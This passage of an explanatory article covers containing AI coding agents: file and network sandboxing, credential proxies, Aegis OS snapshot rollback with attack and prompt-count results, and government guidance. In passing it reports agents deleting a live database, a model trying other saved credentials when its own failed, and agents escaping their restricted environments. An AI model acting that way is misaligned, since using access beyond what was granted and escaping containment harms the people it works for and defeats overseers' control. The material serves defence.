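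If Anna runs the agent directly on her laptop, both deletions succeed. She loses the photographs, the project and the database, except for anything she or the hosting company has backed up.

Now suppose Anna runs the agent in a container but attaches her home directory with permission to change it. The attached folder is the real folder, not a copy, so `rm` deletes the photographs just as before. The agent can delete the database too, because the token is in the attached folder and the hosting company accepts it from any machine. The container protects the laptop's system files, but Anna's ordinary account couldn't have deleted those anyway.

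In the last case, the container holds only a copy of the project, at `/home/anna/shop`. It has no token for the live database, so the hosting company refuses the request. `rm` deletes the copy and the agent's work so far. Anna throws away the container and starts again, which might lose her an hour.

Attaching the home directory gives the agent Anna's settings and saved logins, so everything works immediately, but those logins also allowed the script to delete the database. The safer container is less convenient because Anna has to review the finished changes and bring them back to her real project, and the agent can't investigate a fault that appears only in the live data.

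### Network limits

Willison says limiting an agent's file access is easy, but limiting its network access is "really hard". Coding work regularly needs packages, documentation and online services, and data could leak through any domain on the allow list. For example, an agent allowed to download code from a website may also be able to post there. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its own designs after failures, some of which involved permitted network routes.

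*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the network policy the company uses for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's stored copies instead of the live sites, so a search does not connect the agent to an unknown server.

OpenAI's published configuration allows only the two sandboxed modes, one that can read files and one that can also change the workspace. Administrators enforce these requirements, which employees cannot override. Some commands may run outside the sandbox without approval, but the examples OpenAI gives only read information, such as viewing a pull request or inspecting the state of a server cluster. The rule does not cover commands that change either one.

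OpenAI also logs users' prompts, the agent's tool use, approval decisions and blocked connections. When its security software flags something unusual, another AI agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Such logs would help explain an incident like the one at PocketOS but can't prevent one.

### Credentials that the agent never sees

A network limit can stop an agent from sending a key to a stranger, but the agent can still misuse the key on an approved service. Claude Code's cloud version avoids giving the agent the real key for GitHub. When the agent wants to upload code:

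1. Git, running in the sandbox, sends the request to a proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic made for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the upload goes to the permitted branch.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the user's real GitHub token and forwards it.

A hijacked agent can't steal the real token because the token never enters the sandbox. Willison (2026) highlights this principle in Anthropic's later account of its sandboxes. The agent can still push bad code to the permitted branch, so someone needs to review that branch before merging it.

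Limiting a credential's permissions and limiting its lifetime protect against different problems. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by the later stage of the Nx attack. But if the agent had found PocketOS's token before it expired, only narrower permissions would have protected the database.

An expired or narrow credential can also stop legitimate work overnight. An agent that can read other saved credentials may then try one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when its job could not read its files. Narrow credentials therefore work best in a sandbox that contains no other credentials. Alderson adds that secrets can end up in an agent's session logs, for example when a crashing program prints its settings, so those logs need protection too.

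### Aegis OS and rollback

Snapshots make it possible to undo a mistake that happens inside the sandbox. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, combines them with a sandbox and a single approval at the end of a task. Caper, by contrast, judges the effects of each command before keeping them. With Aegis OS, an agent works as follows:

1. Aegis OS clones the project into a separate workspace. On most modern file systems, the clone shares its data with the original until one of them changes, so it takes up little extra space.
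2. The agent edits files and runs commands in the clone without permission prompts. It can save a snapshot before a risky change and return to it later.
3. When the agent has finished, it asks to copy its changes into the real project. The user approves them, or has already granted a lease that allows such requests for a limited time.
4. Aegis OS checks whether anyone else has changed the same lines. If so, it cancels the whole update.

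On a Mac, Aegis OS cloned a project of 1,000 files in 6.3 milliseconds, while the system's own copy command took 99 milliseconds in its fastest mode. On Linux with the btrfs file system, Aegis OS was slower than the ordinary copy command, taking 15.6 milliseconds compared with 9.9.

Zhao then damaged up to 200 program files at once and timed the recovery. Returning to a snapshot restored all 200 in 8.68 milliseconds, and the project passed its compiler check again. Restoring the files one by one took 20.63 milliseconds. No user would notice the difference, so the main benefit is having an intact copy. Developers can get much of that benefit from simpler tools.

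Aegis OS's effect on permission prompts is more important. Zhao took 28,087 tool requests from the logs of 52 real coding sessions and calculated how many would have triggered a prompt under different rules.

| Rule | Prompts | Share of requests | Average per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | 53.3% | 288 |
| Allow edits in the project and common commands | 8,016 | 28.5% | 154 |
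| Sandboxed clone, approval for each update of the real project | 1,397 | 5.0% | 27 |
| Aegis OS with leases | 315 | 1.1% | 6 |

Allow rules performed poorly partly because 39% of the shell commands joined several commands or contained a short program, and a simple rule can't safely approve such commands. In a sandboxed clone, they can run without a prompt because they can't change the real project.

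The last row is less reassuring than it looks because, while a lease is active, most changes enter the real project without anyone reading them. Aegis OS still prompts the developer about files that often run automatically, such as build scripts, but Zhao concedes that an agent could put harmful code in an ordinary source file that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. The logs come from a single organisation, and nobody measured whether people read 6 prompts more carefully than 288.

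Aegis OS blocked all 80 of Zhao's test attacks. Zhao also tried them on a model of the ordinary sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, where 68 succeeded with network access and 48 without it. Thirty of the attacks involve several agents or organisations sharing a system. Of the other 50, which are more relevant to one developer with one agent, 38 succeeded with network access and 18 without it. Ten of those 18 damaged files in the project folder, which an ordinary sandbox deliberately lets the agent change.

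Zhao wrote the attacks to test particular parts of the system, so these results don't show how often real attacks would succeed. The protection also depends on switching off or intercepting the agent's built-in tools, which could otherwise act outside Aegis OS. An early Linux version seemed to pass some tests only because a configuration error had hidden the workspace. Zhao found and fixed the error, but an ordinary user who saw the attack fail could easily have concluded that the sandbox was working.

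Like Caper's snapshots, rollback covers only local files, so it can't recall an email or retrieve a leaked password.

### Official guidance

Government advice is stricter than common practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the work companies already give them, including changes to production systems.

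The agencies' more specific recommendations are easier to reconcile with everyday coding:

- Give each agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Isolate agents and keep a way to return to a known good state.
- Require human approval for actions that are costly to get wrong, such as deleting critical records.
- Let the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, rather than the agent.

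Requiring approval only for actions that could do serious damage would also reduce approval fatigue. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its warning in August, this time for individuals as well as organisations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more detailed interim advice on 20 August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it recommends always running agents in a sandbox, with network access off by default where possible and credentials that last the shortest practical time. For especially risky work, it suggests a disconnected environment with the necessary tools downloaded in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the sandboxing advice more narrowly, as a recommendation for higher-risk deployments.

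For long tasks, the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions in case the agent loses them when the conversation is compressed, but not relying on instructions alone. Operators should be able to halt an agent immediately by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. They may want to run it during office hours before trying nights and weekends.

A sandbox can have flaws, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had left the restricted environments they were running in, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) and Anthropic's *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026).

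Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting the feedback and its next steps in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

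Some organisations already require sandboxing. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, the rules for developers at the courts service of England and Wales, requires them to run agents in a container that isolates the agents from other work. Such a rule needs enforcement because Claude Code can also start outside the container. Anthropic advises organisations that want to prevent this to control which software employees can install. Organisations can also make Claude Code's built-in sandbox mandatory through central settings, but it covers only shell commands.
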